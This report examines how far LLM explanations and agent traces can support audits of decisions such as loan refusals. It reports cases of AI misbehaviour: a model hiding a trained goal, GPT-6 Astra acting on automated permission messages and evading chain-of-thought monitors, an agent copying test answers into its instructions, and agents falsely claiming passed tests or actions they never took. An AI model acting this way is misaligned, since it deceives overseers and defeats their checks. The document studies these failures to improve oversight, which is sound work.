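*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a December 2025 paper, argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. No short account can list everything that influenced an answer, and the steps it does list may be ones the model really used. Its experiments use small models, which write much less reasoning than current ones, but the logical argument applies to any model.

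The objection matters less to a refused applicant. The hints in these experiments changed the answer, so they were among its main causes. A US lender that left such a factor out of its letter would risk breaching the rule against omitting a principal reason, even if every reason it gave was true.

Models also produce unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents solutions in which a model takes a plainly illogical shortcut without stating it in its reasoning. When the researchers asked models to check their own solutions in a separate conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 of its solutions where people had confirmed such a shortcut, but it also raised 40 false alarms across the same 69 questions. A bank that asked an LLM to check its own reasoning might catch real errors, but its staff would have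 to separate them from many false alarms.

### Adding 36 and 59

Hint experiments show that a model's explanation left something out, but not what the model did instead. Anthropic has developed tools to examine the calculation itself and used them on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes what happened when the model added 36 and 59.

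To add 36 and 59, people learn at school to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. They then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95. Claude instead used two paths at the same time. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. This explanation is clear and would teach a child to add correctly, but it doesn't describe what Claude did. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of adding because those texts don't show how a neural network adds.

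The bank's letter-writing program in the earlier example, which cited the applicant's income instead of her postcode, had the same fault. There, separate programs made the decision and wrote the letter, so a careful auditor might have become suspicious. An LLM both makes the recommendation and explains it, and its training text includes many plausible reasons for refusing loans.

Anthropic found that some, but not all, of Claude's explanations were accurate. When the model computed the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning matched internal steps that the researchers could see. For the cosine of a large number, its explanation described a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When the prompt included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. A reader who saw only the text could not have told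 these cases apart with confidence.

### What internal analysis can offer an auditor

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) explains how this kind of analysis works. Individual units inside an LLM usually perform several unrelated functions, so a list of the active ones is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore build a second model that approximates the first but has units that more often represent one recognisable concept, such as "Texas". They trace how these units affect one another for a particular prompt and draw the most important connections as a graph.

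The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researchers test by changing that model's internal state. For example, Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", and the graph suggested that it had used "Texas" as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" inside the model, it answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the model's own account because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the answer change.

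If a bank claimed that its LLM never considered where an applicant lived, an auditor could use such a test to refute the claim by finding a postcode concept that changed the recommendation. The method can also reveal what a model's answers leave out. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, and analysis of the model's internals found signs of the goal, although the model tended not to reveal it when asked.

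Failing to find such a concept would prove little. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successful graphs capture a small part of what the model did. Each graph covers one prompt, and Anthropic estimated that understanding it took a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. A loan file may contain thousands. The analyst also needs access to the model's internals, and a bank that rents an LLM from another company usually doesn't have it.

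Researchers in 2026 used simpler tools to answer narrower questions. An activation probe is a small program trained to detect one kind of information in a model's internal state. Young reports that Boppana and colleagues (2026) used such probes and found that models often settle on an answer early, then keep writing reasoning that has little effect on it. He also reports that Ye and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning influenced the answer less and less after the first 70–85% of its length. An auditor could use results like these to decide how much weight to give the later parts of a chain of thought.

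Probes are not yet a standard audit tool. In September 2026, OpenAI listed monitoring based on a model's internal activity among the alternatives it was still investigating. For now, internal analysis is not reliable enough to certify that a model's reasons are sound.

### Reasoning text as evidence

A chain of thought can be useful even if it doesn't describe the model's whole calculation. It is monitorable to the degree that a person or another model reading it can detect particular properties of what the model did.

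Guan and colleagues at OpenAI measured this in 2025 with 13 evaluations, and *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) summarises their work. Their score multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none. Monitors that read the model's reasoning did much better than those that had only its actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Asking the model follow-up questions also helped, so the loan officer should keep asking why and treat the replies as leads to check against the file.

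A model's chain of thought can reveal things that a record of its actions does not. OpenAI's system card reports the results of tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking tasks. Astra often asked the user for permission, and in some cases went ahead after receiving only automated messages. From its actions alone, this might look like an honest misunderstanding, but in some of these cases the chain of thought showed that Astra had recognised the messages as automated.

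The evidence is therefore strongest when the text contains something unfavourable. If an LLM's reasoning cites an applicant's foreign-sounding name as a risk, the bank has a serious problem to investigate. But the bank can't conclude that the name made no difference just because the reasoning omits it.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

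Most of the decrease came from shorter reasoning, including more chains of thought that were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of the same length, the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol largely disappeared in several tests but remained in two. One of these two tests used health questions and, judging by its name, added a patient's opinion to them. The addition shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its reasoning looked independent of the addition. This resembles the professor's hint in Young's experiment.

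In the same test, Astra's final answers cited the added cue more often than Sol's did. A patient who read only the answer might therefore have learned more from Astra, while a monitor that read only the reasoning got less information. OpenAI regards the more informative answers as a real improvement, but it does not regard all of Astra's better scores this way. In a test where models hid confidential figures in a document, monitors caught Astra more often because it hid them less skilfully.

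Astra is also better at controlling what its reasoning contains. Telling it about a monitor could lead it to shorten its chain of thought, and it sometimes evaded monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide meaningful reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) emphasises that the evasion findings come largely from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. But its reasoning was also shorter and less informative in tests where nobody had encouraged it to hide anything.

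According to the system card, Astra can also do many more tasks without written reasoning. This matters for the argument of Emmons and colleagues, because a model has to reveal only the steps it can't do silently. OpenAI does not know why Astra's control over its reasoning increased, but found that it grew during training by reward. Guan and colleagues had found that such training did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale then in use, but that finding now looks out of date.

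An auditor therefore needs to know how monitorable the particular model is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish indicators for five conditions on which monitoring depends. One condition is that a monitor learns more from the model's reasoning and actions together than from its actions alone. With Astra, that advantage shrank because its reasoning became less revealing and its actions became more revealing, although monitors that saw the reasoning still did better. If a bank replaces its LLM with a newer version, an auditor can't assume that the new model's reasoning is as good evidence as the old model's.

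### Whether human decisions are explained any better

Some lawyers think that critics expect too much of LLMs. In *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), the law firm Debevoise argues that companies can already explain most LLM decisions about as well as people explain theirs. It distinguishes five kinds of explanation:

- Process explainability covers the steps that people and the AI took.
- Design explainability covers the model's purpose, training and functions.
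- Data explainability covers the information used to train and run it.
- Model explainability covers the internal mechanisms that caused a particular output.
- Rationale explainability covers the factors that weighed most heavily.

Debevoise accepts that nobody can fully explain how an LLM reaches a decision, but argues that nobody can fully explain how a loan officer does either. She may not know how far her view of the economy affected a refusal, or exactly why she doubted that the applicant's second job would last. The lawyers who interview a student for a summer job may each give a different reason for making an offer. Society accepts such decisions if the people who make them can describe the process, the information they used and their main reasons.

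Neither the US rules on refusal letters nor the European court's ruling in CK's case requires an account of every parameter. A bank can record which documents it gave the LLM, which version it used and who approved the result. These records provide process explainability and, by identifying the documents, part of data explainability.

Rationale explainability, which an applicant needs most, is the difficult part. Debevoise concedes that an LLM's answer about why it produced an output "almost certainly won't be accurate". Yet its hiring example assumes that a résumé-scoring tool could name the two factors that counted most. A tool that could do so reliably might well be as explainable as a human reviewer, but the hint experiments show that LLMs often fail to name a factor that changed their answer.

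People may be just as unreliable about their own reasons. Debevoise offers examples but no measurements, and a comparison would require giving loan officers and LLMs the same files with the same planted cues. Even if people did equally badly, Regulation B would not let a bank use that as an excuse for a false reason in a letter.

An LLM also differs from a loan officer in practical ways. A court can question the officer, compare her testimony with her notes and hold her responsible if she lied. An LLM can answer questions too, but each reply is newly generated text, and the bank remains responsible for it. A bank that uses one LLM everywhere may also repeat the same error in every branch, while a prejudiced officer affects the applicants she deals with.

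The bank can repeat the LLM's decisions under controlled conditions, an advantage over a loan officer, who would remember the earlier files, that Debevoise doesn't mention. Suppose the bank takes 500 old files, changes only the postcode, and runs each version ten times to allow for randomness. If the LLM recommends refusal in 30% of the runs with one postcode and 36% with the other, the bank has good evidence that postcode matters, even if no chain of thought mentions it.

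Such a test shows what influences the LLM across many files, but it may not identify the main reasons the bank refused one woman. A bank that needs reliable reasons for every letter could use the LLM only to extract facts, such as her income and the date she changed jobs, and make the decision with a readable scorecard. An employee could then check each fact against the documents, and the reasons in the letter would come from the scorecard's points.

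## People checking an agent's work from its trace

A bank that uses a language model only to gather facts still needs someone to check them. If an agent gathers the facts while the loan officer works on something else, she has only its answer and execution trace when she returns.

### What a trace contains

Suppose she asked the agent for an applicant's average monthly income. In plain words, a short trace might contain the following.

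| Step | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Find the applicant's average monthly income from June to August | Loan officer |
| 2. Plan | Fetch her three payslips and average the net pay | Model |
| 3. Tool call | Search the document store for payslips, with applicant number 4471 and the months June to August | Model |
| 4. Result | Two files found: July, €2,150, and August, €2,150 | Document store |
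| 5. Comment | All three payslips are available | Model |
| 6. Final answer | Her average monthly income was €2,150 | Model |

The applicant number and the months in step 3 are the tool call's arguments, the details that tell the other program what to do.

The model wrote four of the six lines. Only the result came from the outside world, and it contradicts the comment below it. If the applicant earned nothing in June because she was between jobs, her average was €1,433. The officer can catch the mistake by comparing the result with the comment. She could miss it if she reads only the plan, the comment and the answer, because those are consistent with each other.

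Real traces are much longer. For *Atlas*, a study of how people review long agent runs, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who regularly use agents. Their runs lasted from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours, and most interviewees spent at least an hour making sense of the results.

### OpenTelemetry's recording format

Many companies record traces with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logging what software does. Its conventions for generative AI give the items in a trace common names, so different tools can read them. The basic unit is a span, the record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each call to a model. The document is marked "Development", so the details may still change. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for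 agents.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends recording which model responded and how many tokens, or pieces of text, that model received and produced. The most informative part, the messages sent to the model, is "Opt-In", so a trace contains them only if someone chooses to record them. In the documentation's example, these messages include a question about the weather in Paris and the resulting call to a weather program, with "Paris" as its argument.

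Companies have good reason to leave out the messages, which may contain payslips or medical letters. But without them, the trace may show little more than that a certain model received 100 tokens and produced 180. The loan officer could confirm that the agent had run, but perhaps not that it had found only two payslips.

TinyFish's commentary *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* argues that the conventions suit developers better than auditors. They record which agent ran and its version, but not who authorised it to act or within what limits. A company whose auditors ask for this information has to record it separately.

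### A pizza order and two harder tasks

People miss errors even when they have a full trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its trace consists of a plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

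In the first study, the participants ran three tasks at the same time and could step in whenever they wanted:

- add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart
- save a list of all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site
- work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if it went four times a year

Among runs that didn't hit technical errors or run out of time, the outcome was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

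In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held two. The log entry had the same weakness as the comment about the payslips, because it described a result that differed from the actual one.

In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and used an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. If the estimate for a child's day ticket is $5 too low, four visits look $20 cheaper than they are. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents can get a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI flagged it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

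Some participants noticed a problem but accepted the agent's work. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another accepted five of the six tuna recipes as good enough.

The correct answer was also not always clear. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and the three people who noticed wanted to use the average price, the highest price or the weekend price. A trace can show that the agent picked one of these, but only the user can decide whether it was the right one.

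### Three shorter displays

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and that it was hard to find their place again after doing something else. For the second study, the researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes connected by arrows.
- The citation display was a short text explaining the answer, with links from its phrases to screenshots.
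- The specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions that the agent had made.

The participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, looked at finished runs and decided whether each answer was correct. They could still open the full trace. With each display, they judged two wrong answers and one correct one.

| Display | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time |
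|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The figures for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23. Each display was also tested on different tasks, so the specification may have done best partly because its tasks were easier.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable because it had gone to a sensible website and taken the steps they would have taken themselves. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

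A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows which steps the agent took but not how well it carried them out. Opening the right page is a sensible step even if the agent then misreads it. A flowchart of the income check would show the agent fetching and averaging payslips, as it should, but not that the June payslip was missing.

Other participants accepted an answer because it came with evidence, such as a screenshot for each requirement, without looking closely at every screenshot. Several were wary of facts the agent had taken from AI-generated summaries on search pages. Their caution was reasonable, because such a summary appears in the trace as a result from the outside world even though another model wrote it.

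The specification could show what the agent had failed to find, which one participant missed in the other two displays. But some people found its checklist confusing because it didn't follow the order of events. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. On average, they liked the full trace least of the four displays, but those who also ranked the displays for checking an answer put it first.

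### Faster checking and the same errors missed

For the third study, the researchers combined the best features in one display. It placed the requirements and assumptions beside the full trace and linked them to highlighted passages and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark marked an uncertain one, and a red cross marked one that the evidence contradicted.

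Twelve new participants used this display for four answers and an ordinary one for four others. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The participants had about five minutes for each answer and could search the web freely.

Participants gave the right verdict 37 times out of 48 (77%) with the new display and 35 times out of 48 (73%) with the ordinary one. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each group of verdicts imply that participants found no more errors with the new display, recognising 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. The two extra right verdicts came from correct answers, which some participants had wrongly rejected with the ordinary display.

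When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. When they missed an error, their average confidence in their verdict was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one.

The paper expresses such differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results and corrects for small samples. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are conventionally called small, medium and large. The result was 0.18 for overall accuracy, −0.65 for the time taken to find errors and 0.85 for confidence in missed errors. These estimates are imprecise because so few people took part. The 95% interval for time taken includes zero, and the interval for confidence in missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect on that confidence could be negligible or very large.

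Still, the display could make people overconfident. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the trace wrongly described it as met. In the income example, "payslips for three months" would get one. The display would make the model's false comment look like an independent check. One participant said that a tick makes the system look 100% confident.

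Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. One said they could verify individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. Auditors face the same problem with a ledger, because checking every entry doesn't reveal missing ones.

A second reader might help less than expected. If each reader misses 11 of 24 wrong answers and their mistakes are unrelated, neither will catch about 21% of the wrong answers. But two people who read the same reasonable-looking plan will probably tend to miss the same errors.

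The study may even overstate how well people check an agent's work in everyday use, because many participants used the web to do the task themselves, and several said they would not normally make that effort. Doing the task themselves may also have reduced the difference in results between the two displays.

### Displays that did help

Other displays have had better results. VibeTrace draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram and marks failed steps in red. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared VibeTrace with the plain logs of the same runs. AgentGUI is a dashboard that separates an agent's reasoning from its tool calls and shows how long the agent spent on each part of the work. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) compared this dashboard with the agent's standard one.

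PISTA, an agent for Excel, pauses after each important step, explains what it did, shows the formula and lets the user correct that step alone. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) compared PISTA with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

| Study | Who took part | What it measured | Ordinary version | New version |
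|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 20 people with experience of coding agents | Questions answered correctly | 76% | 95% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 people, occupations not stated | Questions answered correctly | 80% | 93% |
| Sabouri and colleagues | 12 graduate students and 4 financial analytics professionals | Subtasks completed | 50% | 53% |

Readers also answered faster, averaging 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 100 without it, and 90 seconds with AgentGUI and 145 without it. Every participant worked both with and without the tool being tested, so differences between people can't explain the gains. However, one low score with the standard dashboard exaggerates AgentGUI's advantage in accuracy.

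These results are consistent with the Magentic-UI studies because the readers had a different task. VibeTrace's multiple-choice questions were about what the agent had done, where an error lay or what had caused it. AgentGUI's were about details such as the time spent on each activity and the files produced, and the quiz indicated where to look. The readers therefore knew what they were looking for, whereas someone who has to approve an answer must first suspect that something is wrong.

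One run in the AgentGUI study illustrates the difference. The agent was asked to improve a set of instructions for answering medical questions. It wrote the answers to the practice questions into the instructions, which its orders did not allow, and scored 100% on those questions but 42% on new ones. A reader could find out how long each step took without noticing that the agent had copied in the answers.

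PISTA hardly changed how much of the task people completed. They detected more issues, 2.1 per session compared with 1.75, but this count includes issues the tool flagged. They also gave fuller explanations of what the agent had done, which is good evidence that they understood it better. But they trusted it more too, and one participant said they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking.

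Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people should take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, because reviewing finished work comes too late. This makes sense for the spreadsheet's owner, who can correct a wrong assumption before other steps build on it, but an auditor who arrives months later can't do that.

Suh and colleagues tested Atlas, which displays a finished run as a tree of the agent's decisions. The tree includes the directions the agent rejected, which could help with the problem of completeness. Fourteen researchers who used Atlas reported that it made the agent's decisions clearer and much less work to review. But these are their own ratings, and in the third Magentic-UI study people became more confident without finding more errors.

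### Errors that nothing marks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared defects that make automatic checks fail with "silent" defects that pass them. Thirty-six people worked on Python programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct and sometimes contained one of the two kinds of defect.

Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects and were often still highly confident. Some tested the code with general checks that could not have exposed the defect. Others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. An organisation that records only whether an employee opened the trace and ran a test therefore learns little about whether she could have found a mistake.

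This helps explain when a display like VibeTrace is useful. One user saw three red steps in a run that had failed to produce a web page. The first came from a search tool's usage limit and was harmless, but the other two led the user to the cause of the failure, which was that the agent had no permission to write files. In the pizza order, the log listed all three items as added, so a display that relied on the log would have had no failure to mark, and the participant needed to look in the cart.

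Silent errors may become harder to catch as agents improve. The runs in the second and third Magentic-UI studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. Newer agents probably make fewer such errors, but people also check less after a run of successes. When Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed users before their experiment, one described examining an agent's work at first, then leaving it alone once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

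A bank can test whether its reviewers are careful enough by planting errors, such as a missing payslip, in some of the traces it gives them and counting how many they catch. Some of the planted errors have to be silent ones that the trace doesn't flag, or the bank will mostly measure how well its reviewers notice flagged errors.

### Auditors and lay readers

None of these studies was designed to test auditors, or customers trying to understand a decision about themselves. The closest participants were the four financial analytics professionals who used PISTA. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that their participants do not represent the wider public. Auditors might do better than engineers because they are trained to compare statements with independent evidence, or worse because they may not know what a tool call was supposed to do.

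In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) asked 20 people to work out why coding agents had failed at programming tasks. Ten were software developers, and the other ten had no technical background and worked in product management, design or data annotation.

From the raw traces, the developers identified the cause correctly 42% of the time and the non-technical participants 18%. The non-technical group took almost 13 minutes on average and rated its confidence at 2.1 out of 7. Unlike many participants in the other studies, these readers seem to have known they had not understood. A bank that answers a customer's complaint by sending the full log is therefore unlikely to have explained anything.

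With a structured report generated from the trace, the non-technical group's accuracy rose to 76% and its confidence to 5.6. This supports the designers, but the exact figures may not be reliable, because each participant saw only one failure in each format and everyone knew from the start that the agent had failed. The paper also lists one planning failure among 32 failures but later attributes 43.8% of failures to planning. A reader who can't follow the raw trace has no way to tell when the report is wrong.

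## Reports written from traces for non-technical readers

Someone who can't follow a raw trace needs a summary of it, and often the agent that did the work writes that summary. A developer gives a coding agent a task and later reads a message about which files the agent changed and whether the tests passed. A loan officer who delegates an income check would get a similar message. A separate program can also write the report from the trace, so the reader doesn't depend on the agent's own account. But that program usually contains a language model too, which can make its own mistakes.

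### What agents report about their own work

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' final messages with their logs in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The logs contain 355,942 tool calls, which the software that runs the agent records automatically, so the agent cannot reword them.

The researchers matched each claim in a message to at most one tool call, and on average the messages covered only 9.4% of the calls. Coverage was low mostly because the messages were short, and few readers would want a list of every file the agent opened. The median session had 59 calls and the median message made four claims, so even if each claim matched a different call, the message would cover only 7% of them.

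In another test, a language model was given only the final message and had to reconstruct which kinds of action the agent had taken. It scored 0.20 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. This score is also less damning than it looks, because the measure penalises omissions. A model that inferred only six actions from a message about a 59-call session, all correctly, would score 0.18 because it left out the other 53.

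The false claims are more worrying than the omissions. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had created a pull request, a proposal to merge its code into the project, but the log contained no such action. About a third of all claims were about outcomes, such as tests passing. Readers most need to check these claims, but a log often can't confirm them directly.

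It is unclear how common such false claims are. Where simple rules could not match a claim to the log, a language model judged whether the log supported it. By this method, 35.3% of all claims were unsupported. But when the researchers checked 99 of the model's judgments by hand, they agreed with only 56%. The model had accepted 66 of the 99 claims, and the researchers accepted 36. They therefore treat 35.3% as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it.

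A reader also can't recognise a troubled session by how much the message leaves out. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, messages left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the log than in other sessions.

### Whether reports drift back to the plan

Many agents write a plan before they start, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether the final message describes the plan rather than what the agent did. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file twice but never runs the tests. Its final message lists all three planned steps as done.

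Two of the three planned steps appear in the log in the right order, so the agent's divergence from its plan is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. All three steps in the message match the plan, but only two match the log. The researchers' "repair index" is the share that matches the plan minus the share that matches the log, or 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive value means the message resembles the plan more than the log.

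The median index across 2,327 sessions was zero, so messages did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose as agents diverged further from their plans (correlation 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that messages drift back towards the plan when the agent has abandoned it.

Part of this correlation is built into the measures. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so everything in the message that matches the plan also matches the log. The index can therefore be positive only when the agent has departed from its plan, whatever the agent writes. To estimate how much of the correlation is built in, the researchers could pair each plan and log with a message from an unrelated session and see how much the index still rises.

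### How a separate program can build the report

The simplest alternative is to give the trace to another language model and ask for a summary, but that model may repeat the agent's unsupported claims. Vineis and colleagues therefore put a structured report between the trace and the text. Their method works as follows:

1. The software converts the trace into a standard list of steps. It separates what the agent wrote, including notes and inputs to tools, from what the tools returned.
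2. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements that someone could check one at a time.
3. For each step, a language model proposes which requirements the agent's next action treats as settled, and which ones the agent's own statements or outside results support. Each proposal must point to a passage in the trace.
4. Ordinary code discards proposals that point to nothing or to the wrong kind of source.
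5. Fixed rules then give each requirement one of eight labels.
6. A language model writes the narrative from the labelled report alone, without access to the trace.

The labels cover every combination of three yes-or-no questions.

| Agent treats it as settled | Its own statements support it | Outside results support it | Label | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully Grounded | No |
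| Yes | Yes | No | Self Grounded | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally Grounded | No |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | Yes |
| No | No | No | Genuine Gap | No |
| No | Yes | No | Missed Internal Evidence | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Missed External Evidence | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed Recognition | Yes |

### A ticket price that no tool returned

Suppose a user asks when a museum opens on Sunday and how much an adult ticket costs. The agent fetches a page from the museum's website that gives the Sunday opening time as 10 a.m. but lists no prices. It then answers that the museum opens at 10 and a ticket costs €12.

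The software makes the opening time and the price separate requirements. The agent states both as settled in its answer. The web page supports the opening time, which is "Externally Grounded", but nothing in the trace supports the price, which is "Ungrounded". The narrative could then read: "The agent found the opening time on the museum's website. It gave a ticket price of €12, but the record contains no source for this price." A user who reads this knows to check the price before going to the museum.

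If the agent had noted that adult tickets cost €12 before answering, the method would count the note as support from the agent's own statements and label the price "Self Grounded", which it doesn't treat as a mismatch. The same could happen if the agent had used a calculator to work out 4 × 12, because the method also counts tool inputs as the agent's own statements. In either case, the user would be no better informed about the price, but a reader who looks only for mismatches would no longer find one.

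The bank's income check has the same problem. If the software made the missing June payslip a requirement, that requirement could be labelled "Self Grounded" because of the agent's false comment about the payslip. A bank using the method should treat that label as a warning for any fact that needs outside evidence, such as a person's income.

The labels also don't cover evidence that contradicts the agent. If the web page had listed €15 and the agent had answered €12, the label would depend on whether the language model in the third step classified the page as support for the price.

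### Testing the labelled reports

Vineis and colleagues tested their method on 548 traces of agents answering questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose AI assistants, and HotpotQA, where each answer requires combining several facts. For comparison, they had a language model fill in the same structured report in a single attempt, and had it explain the raw trace directly. The same small model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the reports and narratives in every version.

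For 32 of the traces, a human annotator also filled in a structured report. The software's score is the share of the annotator's entries that it reproduced. For example, a trace with five steps and three requirements has 15 entries, and the software scores 0.8 if it reproduces 12 of them. An entry counts as wrong if any part of it differs from the annotator's, including the passage cited as evidence.

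The method scored 0.816 on average, and the single attempt scored 0.061, partly because under the strict rule one wrong detail fails an entry. The method did best on traces from the two agents that Vineis and colleagues had built themselves, scoring 0.904 and 0.842. On traces collected by other researchers, it scored 0.644, which means that more than a third of the entries contained at least one error. This lowest score is the most relevant to auditors, who usually receive traces from somebody else's system.

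People rated 97% of the method's narratives positively for overall quality, compared with 31% of the direct explanations. They found 73% of the direct explanations reasonably complete but judged 46% unfaithful to the trace, so a reader without the trace could easily have been satisfied with them. The language model also failed to produce any direct explanation for 99 of the 548 traces, even after 20 attempts.

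Rating all the narratives by hand would have taken too long, so another language model, a version of Muse Spark 1.2, served as an automated judge. Of the direct explanations that both the judge and people rated, the judge approved the overall quality of 83%, while people approved 22%. The judge was better at assessing faithfulness when it could compare a narrative with the method's structured report, and it rejected 14 of the 16 narratives that people considered unfaithful to the trace. But a judge that relies on the structured report can't detect errors in it.

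The method is meant for non-technical users, but the study did not test whether they understood the narratives or caught more errors with them. In Joshi's experiment with coding agents, structured reports helped non-technical readers find the cause of a failure, although they knew in advance that a failure had occurred.

### LEDGER and the evidence behind a claim

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) starts from the agent's claims rather than the user's goal. LEDGER records a session and turns it into a graph of actions, files and claims. Labelled links between them show, for example, that a script produced a table, a test checked a change or a result supports a claim. A reviewer picks a claim, follows the links back to the evidence and opens the original record.

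To check the claim "All tests pass", the reviewer would look for a link to a test run. For the museum ticket, LEDGER might link the price to the web page, and the reviewer would open the page and find no price there. Vineis and colleagues' narrative would state directly that the price is not on the page, while LEDGER makes it easier for someone with more time to examine the evidence.

In one of two examples that Kim and colleagues present, an agent analysed air-quality data. A reviewer can go from the agent's conclusion about daily pollution to a plot, and from the plot to the script that drew it. The script failed on its first run, and the agent then repaired it.

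In the other example, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a widely used Python library. After its first tests passed, it checked how similar functions handle missing data, corrected its code, and added and ran another test. Its final message mentioned one passing run, but the graph shows which test covered which behaviour.

The researchers ran and reviewed both sessions themselves and report no user study, so there is no evidence yet that LEDGER helps reviewers find more errors. The Magentic-UI display that linked requirements to evidence did not help reviewers find more errors.

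LEDGER copies the original records automatically, but a language model decides which of them belong together and how to link them. Kim and colleagues warn that these choices can be incomplete or wrong. If a claim has no link to any evidence, either the evidence doesn't exist or LEDGER missed it. A false link is more dangerous because a busy reviewer may accept it without opening the record. The original records remain available, but checking a link against them requires someone who can read them.

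### How well language models find faults in traces

These methods depend on language models reading traces correctly. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 148 traces in which software experts had marked 841 errors. The experts spent 30 to 40 minutes on each trace. The traces of agents answering GAIA questions averaged about 287,000 tokens, as much text as several novels. The rest, from agents fixing real software problems in the SWE-bench collection, were about twice as long.

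A model got credit for an error only if it identified both the error's location and its type. The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did this for 18.3% of errors in the GAIA traces and 5.0% in the SWE-bench traces.

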